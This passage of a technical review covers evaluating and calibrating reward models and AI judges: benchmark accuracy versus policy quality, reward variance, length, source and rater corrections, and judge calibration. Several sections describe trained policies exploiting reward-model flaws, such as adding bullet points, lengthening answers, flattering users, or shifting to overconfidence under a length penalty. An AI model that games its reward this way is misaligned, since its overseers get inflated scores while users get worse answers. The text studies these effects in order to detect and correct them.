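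With PPO, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies, and only the weakest reward models produced noticeably worse ones. The similarly good policies were about level with a DPO policy that averaged 60.3 on nine benchmarks, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores also produced poor policies when the developer had built them from a different model than the policy or trained them on a different kind of prompt. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly with Tulu 3, although Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 were trained from the same base model. The team found the same problem when they repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty, but didn't establish exactly why matching the reward model to the policy matters. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring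 reward model to their own model, rather than use the finished reward model.

The PPO results may look better than a developer could expect in practice, because for each reward model the team reported the best policy from any point in training and across several settings. If a policy improved and then declined through over-optimisation, the reported result would not show the decline.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

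Lai and colleagues found a clearer failure of benchmark scores. They compared two AI judges, RRM-32B, a model trained for judging, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. Both explain their reasoning before choosing the better answer, and they had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks. The team then used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the reasons behind the judges' correct verdicts were sound.

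| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Arena votes | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Each judge then supplied the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but the policy trained with RRM-32B performed worse as training continued.

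A judge can pick the better answer because of a feature that accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset about a bad presentation. The better answer is sympathetic and also uses bullet points, and the judge prefers it because of the bullet points.

Suppose that in 75% of test pairs, the better answer is the one with bullet points. A reward model that checks only for bullet points will be 75% accurate, the same as one that evaluates content but gets a quarter of the pairs wrong. During training, however, the policy can easily add bullet points to every answer. The first reward model will reward this even if the content gets worse, and once every answer has bullet points, its scores give no useful guidance. The second will still favour better content most of the time.

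The team also calculated how often each judge gave both the right verdict and sound reasons. This measure correlated with the policies' final performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. But there were only seven policies, and the low figures for accuracy depend largely on the one trained with RRM-32B. Without it, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The comparison is good evidence that accuracy can miss a serious flaw, but weaker evidence that checking the reasons generally predicts performance much better.

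Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so a judge that gives a valid reason different from the reference might fail the check. The team compared Gemini's checks with human annotators' judgments and found them reliable.

Lai and colleagues trained the judges with a reward that required both a correct verdict and matching reasons. A policy trained with the resulting 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 when the judge was rewarded only for correct verdicts. Training on verdicts alone raised the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with this judge still did slightly better than the one trained with the original Qwen3-14B, so worse reasoning doesn't always lead to a worse policy.

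### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every output correctly for sound reasons and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that learning is slow when the outputs a policy is likely to write all receive nearly the same score. They measure this with the reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

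Both averages are over the policy's own outputs for a prompt, so the same reward model can have high variance with one policy and low variance with another.

Consider a policy that can write only three outputs, A, B and C, each with a probability of one third. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, each output has its own weight, and its probability is proportional to exp(weight). One training step then changes each weight by

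step size × probability × (score − average score)

The table shows one step of size 1 with two reward models. The first ranks all three pairs correctly, while the second wrongly ranks C above B.

| Output | True quality | Score, accurate model | Score, inaccurate model | New probability, accurate model | New probability, inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.9 | 33.4% | 39.1% |
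| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 33.3% | 29.9% |
| C | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 33.2% | 31.0% |

The average true quality starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.001 with the accurate reward model and by 0.041 with the inaccurate one, about 37 times as much. Both policies would eventually learn to write A, but the one trained with the accurate reward model would take far longer.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

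(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second proof assumes a separate weight for each output, as in the example, and both proofs assume exact calculations instead of random samples. The team's experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, a policy improved more with an imperfect reward model than with the true reward, because the imperfect model separated the outputs more widely.

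In the three-output example, multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would solve the problem but undo any calibration they had. Conversely, correcting overconfidence with a slope of 0.5 reduces the scores' variance to a quarter. Developers can avoid this conflict by using calibrated scores for forecasts and rescaling them for training. But one scaling factor can't help a reward model that separates outputs well on some prompts and barely at all on others.

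Nearly equal scores can be correct. If people are evenly divided between a policy's outputs, a calibrated reward model should give those outputs similar scores.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang and colleagues extend this analysis to individual scoring errors. They use the same kind of training step, in which an output's probability rises faster when the output is already likely and scores well above the policy's average.

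This can trap a policy on mediocre outputs. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. In the first step, the best output's weight rises by 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, while the mediocre output's weight rises by 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284. As the mediocre output comes to dominate, the average reward approaches 0.8, and further training does little to shift the policy toward the best output.

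Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a score of −1. The average falls to −0.98 and only the best output gains weight, so the error helps the policy. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

| Scoring error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad output |
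| A bad output that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Harmless, unless it is the best output |
| An output that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless in the short run |
| A mediocre output that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Helpful |

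The fourth type of error becomes more dangerous with longer training. The proof that rare outputs do little harm holds only if their initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time. OpenAI's most heavily optimised summariser wrote text that its starting model would almost never have produced, so an output's initial rarity offers little protection when training is long.

The team demonstrated the problem on a task with two formatting rules that a program could check. When one rule was much easier for the policy to satisfy at first, awarding half a point for each rule could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both rules could teach it both. In some cases, though, partial credit worked better.

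### An accuracy measure that forgives harmless errors

Ordinary ranking accuracy penalises all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which counts an example as correct if

highest score of a rejected output < the larger of (score of the preferred output, policy's average score)

Suppose the policy's outputs have an average score of 2. If the preferred output scores 0.5 and the rejected one scores 1, the pair counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training will discourage the rejected output anyway. If the rejected output scores 2.5, the pair counts as an error under both measures. Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient, since it does not penalize a reward model for scoring an excellent output below the policy's average. A developer must sample outputs from the policy to calculate it, but this takes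 little compute compared with training.

The team trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and repeated every run three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8. Giving less weight to outputs that the policy rarely produces didn't consistently help.

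Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts. So a developer with the budget for only a few human ratings should collect them on prompts that the policy will see in training.

The main "true" rewards in this experiment came from ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models in the Arena test. Its preferences matched only 60.6% of human votes in that test, barely more than the baseline that favours longer answers. The trends were similar with a different reward model as the standard and with a GPT model as the judge. The weak correlations are therefore evidence about how well accuracy predicts the preferences of other models, and the correlation with human ratings could be stronger or weaker.

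## Correcting a finished reward model for source, length and rater

A finished reward model may make one particular kind of mistake, such as overrating long answers. The slope and intercept described in the first section can't fix this, because they give any two outputs with the same original score the same corrected score. Three more specific corrections also use information about the output or the rater.

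| Correction | Extra information | Human data needed | Can it change which output scores higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Which chatbot wrote the output | Arena Scores of two chatbots | Yes |
| Length | Number of characters | None | Yes |
| Rater | Who gave the rating | Several ratings from each rater | Almost never |

### Chatbots that score too high

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used five reward models to score chatbots' answers to 805 questions. Chatbots with higher Arena Scores, which are based on human votes, generally received higher reward-model scores, but a few scored far higher than their Arena Scores would predict. One was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small open model that sometimes outscored much stronger chatbots. The overrated chatbots had all gone through preference training, often on labels from an AI model, and may have picked up features that reward models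 overvalue.

The correction, also called CHARM, has five steps.

1. An overrated chatbot and a reference chatbot answer the same 20,000 prompts.
2. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt. The developer converts each score gap into a win probability and averages the probabilities.
3. The Elo formula gives the win rate that the two chatbots' Arena Scores imply.
4. The developer finds the single number that, when added to all the overrated chatbot's scores, makes the two win rates equal.
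5. The developer labels the answer with the higher adjusted score as the better one in each pair, and trains the reward model further on these pairs.

Suppose the two chatbots have equal Arena Scores, and the reward model favours the overrated one by 3 on one prompt and by 1 on another. The predicted win rates are 95% and 73%, which average 84% instead of 50%. Subtracting 2 from the overrated chatbot's scores changes the gaps to 1 and −1, so the predicted win rates average 50%. This changes the label on the second pair, and the reward model is then trained on the new label.

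Arena Scores determine only the average correction, so CHARM flips the labels of the pairs with the closest scores, whether or not the reward model got those pairs wrong. In the example, the reward model might have overrated the first answer by 4 because of its formatting and scored the second correctly. The true gaps would then be −1 and 1, and both of CHARM's labels would be wrong.

The benchmark results suggest that the new labels help more often than they hurt. Zhu and colleagues used Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO as the overrated chatbot and GPT-4o-mini as the reference. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same pairs with its own uncorrected labels. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench. "Mismatch" is the error in the predicted win rate, divided by the expected win rate of the chatbot expected to win more often.

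| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | Control | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

A mismatch of 0.639 means Skywork's predicted win rate was at least 32 percentage points too high. CHARM raised average accuracy by 0.74 points over the original reward models and by 0.64 over the control. The gain was largest for Skywork, whose accuracy on chat questions rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. But accuracy on the benchmark's hard pairs fell for three of the five reward models. Zhu and colleagues left training a policy with the corrected models to future work.

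They also found that Skywork's predicted win rates moved closer to those implied by Arena Scores, even for two chatbots that they had not used in the correction. This is evidence of less bias only if the Arena Scores are fair. As the previous section described, Arena voters tend to favour longer answers. If a chatbot gains 35 Elo points from its style, its expected win rate against an equally good rival is 55%. CHARM would leave this 5-percentage-point advantage in place, and would add it to a reward model that had correctly predicted 50%. In both cases the mismatch would fall to zero, so the bias would appear fully corrected.

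If the developer wants to remove the effects of length or style, Arena Scores adjusted for them would be a better target. The adjustment assumes that voters' preference for longer answers isn't a response to better content. Whether that is true also matters when a developer corrects the reward model for length directly.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of two parts:

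score = quality + bias(length)

They estimate the bias from the average score of outputs with similar lengths. For two answers A and B, the correction is

corrected gap = score gap − (average score at A's length − average score at B's length)

For example, 1,500-character answers might have an average reward of 2.2 and 500-character answers an average of 1.0. If a long answer scores 2.5 and a short one 1.6, the long answer leads by 0.9. But the expected lead from length alone is 1.2, so the corrected gap is −0.3 and the short answer ranks higher.

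The preferred version of the method fits a separate line around each length, giving the most weight to outputs of similar length and less to outliers. It can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. It needs no human ratings because it assumes that average true quality is the same at every length, so it treats any trend in scores with length as bias.

If longer answers really are better on average, the method removes credit for real quality. Suppose each extra 1,000 characters adds 0.5 to true quality and the reward model wrongly adds another 0.5. Scores then rise by 1 per 1,000 characters, and the method subtracts the whole increase. Huang and colleagues allow for this with a multiplier on the correction, which should be 0.5 in this example. A developer can't determine the right multiplier from the scores alone, since the same trend could be all bias or all quality. Estimating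 it requires human judgments of long and short answers, preferably from raters who check the content.

Longer answers can be better because they are more complete. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested six AI judges that graded answers against lists of criteria. Within a single question, the typical rank correlation between length and score ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 across the judges. Yet two language models that wrote about 230 and 520 characters per answer had nearly equal average scores, at 0.875 and 0.868 respectively. The judges seem to have rewarded answers that covered more criteria, which were usually the longer answers to a given question. A length correction fitted to answers to the same question would have removed credit for completeness.

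#### Results on benchmarks and trained policies

Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 33 reward models using RewardBench. It raised the average score by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when they first subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. The penalty alone raised it by 2.18 points. The worst result was a loss of about one point.

RewardBench favours length corrections because its preferred answers are often the shorter ones. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on the benchmark and 90% on its hard chat questions. The best multiplier for the correction was 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole estimated effect of length. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the benchmark's bias towards short answers.

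The team also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies, and a further adjustment removed the estimated effect of length from its verdicts.

| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
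| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

The correction beat the fixed penalty in all four cases, though the fixed penalty also achieved most of the improvement over the original scores. Both the training scores and the win rates discount length, so this test can't show whether the correction removed useful detail. Eight other benchmarks provide more independent evidence. DPO with the original scores lowered the policies' average on these benchmarks by 1.8 to 8.4 points, and the length correction prevented between a third and two-thirds of that loss.

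#### When one bias replaces another

A policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more may exploit something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

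This was a fixed penalty, not Huang and colleagues' correction. But Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score calculated only on a fixed set of outputs can distinguish a successful correction from one that goes too far or shifts the policy to another bias. This is true even if the developer knows the true quality of every output, because a policy trained with the new scores produces different outputs. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures.

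They recommend testing a correction with at least two policies, using either best-of-N selection or training, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. CHARM's benchmark gains don't meet this standard. Huang and colleagues trained policies but didn't track confidence or flattery.

### Raters who use the scale differently

One person may give a decent answer 60 out of 100 where another gives it 80. A single correction fitted to everyone's ratings will be too high for the first person and too low for the second. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a separate line for each rater:

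predicted rating = rater's intercept + rater's slope × reward-model score

The intercept captures how generous the rater is, and the slope how widely the rater spreads ratings between good and bad answers. With only a few ratings per person, both are unreliable. PEBS therefore uses shrinkage, which moves each rater's values towards the average for all raters:

weight = between-rater variance / (between-rater variance + sampling variance)

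final value = weight × rater's own value + (1 − weight) × average value

Between-rater variance measures how much raters truly differ, while sampling variance measures how much one rater's estimate would change by chance with a different set of ratings.

Suppose a rater's four ratings average one point above the shared prediction, and both variances are 0.25. The weight is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, so PEBS raises the predictions for this rater by half a point and attributes the other half to chance. Sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so the correction for the same one-point excess would be 0.2 points after one rating and 0.8 after sixteen.

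PEBS estimates the between-rater variance by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the raters' fitted values. If the result is negative, PEBS sets it to zero and every rater gets the average line. PEBS does this separately for slopes and intercepts.

#### The 8.58% reduction

Raj tested PEBS on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The test used 1,394 people with at least six ratings each. Raj fitted the lines on four-fifths of each person's ratings and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating the split so that each rating was tested once. The error in the table is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

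| Correction | Error (rating points) | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for everyone, but by only 1.7% compared with using separate lines without shrinkage. An error of 23 points on a 100-point scale is still large.

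Most of the gain came from the intercepts. Shrinking only the intercepts reduced the error by 7.46%, and this kind of gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward-model scores to remove their information. Knowing whether someone is a generous rater helps predict that person's next rating, but not which answer is better. It is also of little use for training a policy with GRPO, which cancels any constant added to the scores of all the answers to a prompt.

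Like any correction with a positive slope, PEBS leaves ranking accuracy unchanged. It was 68.34% with both PEBS and the single line. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage.

The gain was also smaller under stricter tests. It was 7.55% when Raj predicted people's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when Raj held out a whole conversation at a time. In the second test, P-GenRM, which groups people with similar preferences, reduced the error by 8.13%, but it requires more computation to make predictions.

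#### New and unusual raters

PEBS can't personalise predictions for someone who hasn't rated anything, so a new rater gets the average line. PEBS did worse than the average line with about three ratings per rater, and better with five or more. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the average line. Demographic information can't replace the missing ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically clear link to the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in intercepts.

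PEBS increased the error for 28% of raters. Shrinkage treats an unusual rater with few ratings as probably closer to the average than they appear, which is wrong for people who really are unusual. If people from under-represented groups have given fewer ratings, shrinkage pulls their views hardest towards the average. Raj recommends checking the errors for minority raters separately when their views matter to a decision.

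### A majority, an average or the spread of opinion

Five people might rate one answer 1, 1, 7, 7 and 7, and another 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Both answers average 4.6. The most common rating is 7 for the first answer and 5 for the second, so a majority vote favours the first, even though two people strongly disliked it. Before correcting a reward model, a developer has to decide whether it should predict the majority's choice, the average rating or the full spread of ratings.

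The three corrections have different targets. CHARM matches an average win rate among Arena voters, then turns each pair into a single winner. The length correction uses no human judgments, so it keeps whatever target the reward model was trained on. PEBS predicts individual ratings, and a developer can compute an average or a spread from them. It can represent differences in how harshly people rate, but because nearly all the slopes are positive, it predicts almost no disagreement about which answer is better.

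Other methods allow this kind of disagreement. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that can adapt to a particular person, including someone who isn't in the training data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward models. If three out of five score A above B, the method predicts that 60% of people would prefer A. The paper proves that even a small set of reward models can represent varied preferences accurately.

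#### Training an AI judge to predict the split

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to estimate the probability that a random member of a population would prefer answer B to answer A. They compared two ways to use 50,000 votes. In the first, they trained a judge to reproduce the split among ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs of answers. In the second, they used one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the squared error (Brier score) of its prediction. One vote per pair is enough because the average reward is highest when the prediction equals the true share of people who prefer B. If that share is 70%, a prediction of 70% gets an average reward of 0.79, while a prediction of 100% gets 0.70.

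The table shows results for judges built on Gemma-2-9B. The test pairs had ten votes each.

| Judge | Squared error against the vote split | Calibration error (points) | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 0.116 | 12.9 | 80.7% |
| Without training, with a fitted slope | 0.084 | 8.3 | 80.7% |
| Ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs | 0.097 | 9.7 | 83.1% |
| One vote on each of 50,000 pairs | 0.076 | 8.8 | 87.1% |

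One vote per pair on many pairs worked better than ten votes per pair on fewer pairs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of prompts, but the two methods also train the judge differently, so variety may not be the only reason. The fitted slope had the lowest calibration error, but it couldn't correct any of the judge's choices. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the base model instead, reinforcement learning had a lower calibration error than the slope, at 10.2 points compared with 15.3.

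The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to answer as a series of randomly chosen personas, so the results show that a judge can learn a spread of simulated opinion. In a test with real people, the Gemma judge matched the majority of three human experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Whether the judge also predicts how people's votes split remains untested.

### How many raters an item needs

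If 60% of people prefer A to B, most members of a randomly chosen panel of five will prefer B about 32% of the time. Researchers often use one to five raters per item. According to Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, three to five are often too few, and capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

Their article summarises *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which used simulated raters based on five sets of real ratings. The team created one model whose answers followed the raters' distribution and another whose answers partly departed from it. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would reliably show the difference. The table gives this total, followed in brackets by the number of ratings per item that gave the strongest result.

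| Ratings | Matching the majority | Matching the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job-related tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job-related tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Collecting one or two ratings on as many items as possible was usually best for matching the majority rating, but collecting many ratings on fewer items was better for matching the spread of ratings.

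The very high numbers of ratings per item are impractical, because a developer who has 1,000 ratings and uses 120 per item can test only eight items, too few to cover the prompts a chatbot receives. The best number also depended on the statistical test. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval, the best number for matching the spread was only one to eight. They didn't check their recommendations on newly collected ratings because that was beyond their budget.

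*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters rises when a simulation also tracks how the same rater behaves across items. For one measure on the chatbot safety data, it rose from 40 to 100. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. It didn't test large panels, and it ranked systems rather than measuring how opinion was divided.

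A basic calibration check is also more precise with one rating per pair, given the same total number of ratings. Suppose a reward model predicts 70% for a group of pairs, but people split 50 to 50 on half of them and 90 to 10 on the rest. With one rating on each of 400 pairs, chance typically moves the observed average by 2.3 percentage points. With ten ratings on each of 40 pairs, it moves the average by 3.8 points, because a smaller sample of pairs is more likely to contain too many of one kind.

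A developer can't tell from single ratings that the prediction is 20 points off for every pair, because the errors cancel out across pairs. To detect this, the developer can collect one rating on most pairs and ten or more on a small random subset.

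## Causal Judge Evaluation: calibrating an AI judge on a small labelled sample

A developer choosing between versions of a chatbot needs to know how highly people would rate each version's answers on average. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) estimates this by combining many cheap scores from an AI judge with a few expensive labels. The labels can be human ratings or later outcomes, such as whether users keep their subscriptions. The method (CJE) has five steps.

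1. Collect labels for a small share of an existing policy's answers, typically 5% to 25%.
2. Fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected labels.
3. Have each new policy answer the same prompts, score its answers with the judge, convert the scores with the curve and average them.
4. Put an interval around this average that allows for error in the curve.
5. Label a small sample of each new policy's answers and test whether the curve still fits them on average.

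### The surrogate index

The idea of converting early or easily collected measurements into expected outcomes comes from economics, where the outcome being studied may take years to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposed predicting the late outcome from several early ones. The surrogate index is the average late outcome among people with the same early outcomes and background. Researchers estimate it from a separate group whose late outcomes they already know. They then calculate it for everyone in a new experiment, and the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect.

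The version published in 2025 tests the index on a Californian job programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The team set those results aside and learned the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people in three other places. Using data from Riverside's first six quarters, the index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. The average effect during those quarters was 11.7 points, so a researcher who assumed that early gains would last would have predicted nearly twice the true effect. Some companies take this shortcut, and *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that the simplest surrogate in use is the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor.

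CJE uses the same structure.

| | Job programme | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The programme | A new policy |
| Early or cheap measure | First six quarters of records | Judge score |
| Late or expensive outcome | Employment over nine years | Label |
| Source of the link between them | Three other places | Labelled answers from an existing policy |

The index is correct under three assumptions. First, the treatment must be randomly assigned, or researchers must be able to adjust for the factors that determine who receives it. Second, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early outcomes in the index. Third, people with the same early outcomes and background must have the same average late outcome in both groups. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't test these assumptions while the experiment's late outcomes are missing.

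A developer with an AI judge is often better placed, because people can label some of a new policy's answers straight away. CJE uses these labels to check whether the predictions are right on average for that policy. Being right on average is a weaker condition than the second and third assumptions, since errors on individual answers can cancel out.

Later checks of the index have had mixed results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), its estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), Bernard, Lee and Wang compared it with the results of nine long-running trials in developing countries and found that it tended to underestimate effects.

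### When the proxy rises and the outcome falls

The surrogate paradox arises when a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms. Irregular rhythms were associated with cardiac deaths, so the drug won approval. Later trials showed that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

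The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose that, among its current answers, those the judge scores 10 points higher get human ratings 5 points higher. A new version flatters the user in every answer, which raises the judge's scores by 10 points and lowers human ratings by 5. A curve fitted to the old answers will predict that human ratings rise by 5 points.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways the paradox can arise, and all three have counterparts in chatbots. First, the treatment may do harm that the proxy doesn't measure, as the flattery does here. Second, something else may cause both the proxy and the outcome. A model's knowledge of a subject may make its answers both detailed and correct, but training it to add detail won't add knowledge. Third, the treatment may improve the proxy for some people and affect the outcome for others. A new policy could raise judge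 scores on easy questions, where human ratings were already high, while its answers to hard questions get worse.

A second proxy can reduce the risk. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advert, which attracts clicks but no purchases. An index that combines clicks with time spent on the shop's website is less likely to overrate the advert.

### From judge scores to expected labels

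CJE fits its curve by isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing curve with the smallest squared distance from the labels. Suppose the labelled answers are sorted by judge score and split into five equal groups.

| Group | Average label | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Highest scores | 0.9 | 0.9 |

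The second and third averages are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both groups their mean, 0.45. The overall mean stays at 0.54. If the fourth average had been 0.3, below the pooled value of 0.45, the method would have pooled the second, third and fourth groups at 0.4.

Keeping the mean unchanged matters because the aim is to estimate an average. Ruling out decreases makes sense when labels are scarce and a small dip is probably chance. But if people dislike the answers that the judge likes best, the curve will level off where it should fall. The curve is also flat beyond the highest and lowest labelled scores, so all answers beyond the same end get the same value. If more than 5% of a policy's scores lie outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at the edges, Landesberg and Narayan advise developers to report how the policies rank but not their values.

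A judge may also give the same score to answers that people rate differently. Suppose that, among answers with a judge score of 80, short ones have an average label of 0.80 and long ones 0.65. If the labelled sample contains equal numbers of each, the curve predicts 0.725 for both. If 90% of a new policy's answers at this score are long, their true average is 0.665, so the curve is 0.06 too high.

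The recommended version of CJE therefore has two stages. It first fits a smooth function that predicts the label from the judge score and the answer's length. It then ranks the answers by this prediction and fits an isotonic curve from rank to label. The length correction in the previous section had to assume that average quality is the same at every length. Here the labels show how much of the judge's preference for long answers is justified, provided the labeller doesn't share the judge's bias.

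Calibrating with more inputs takes more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares ways to combine up to seven AI judges. The most flexible method kept a separate average label for every pattern of verdicts. Simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, because the flexible one had too few labels for many patterns. In artificial data where the label depended on six judges jointly, the flexible method's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered all the patterns.

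### Widening the interval

Suppose a developer scores 5,000 answers and fits the curve to 250 labels. A different 5,000 answers would barely change the average, but a different 250 labels could change the curve and shift every prediction at once. The interval has to cover both sources of error:

total variance = variance from the choice of answers + variance from the fitted curve

In an experiment by Landesberg and Narayan with 1,000 answers and labels for 5% of them, the curve contributed about 90% of the total.

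They estimate the total with a bootstrap. They draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then refit the curve and recalculate the policy's average. They do this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each estimate also includes a correction for bias:

estimate = average converted score + average residual on the labelled answers

The residual is the label minus the converted score. For each residual they use a curve fitted without that part of the data.

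A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored error in the curve contained it only 15% to 52% of the time. A simpler method, which refits the curve with one part of the labels left out at a time, raised this to 70% to 89%. The bootstrap with the bias correction reached 93% to 99%.

### Testing each new policy

The average residual over all of a policy's answers is exactly the error in that policy's estimated value. A developer can therefore label a random sample of a new policy's answers and test whether their average residual is zero. For a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real shift 80% of the time, the number of labels is about

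(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of residuals)² / shift²

If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 280 labels (7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy, which would reliably detect only larger shifts under the same assumption.

| Labels | Shift detected 80% of the time | Margin of error for the average residual |
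|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | ±0.08 |
| 100 | 0.08 | ±0.06 |
| 200 | 0.06 | ±0.04 |
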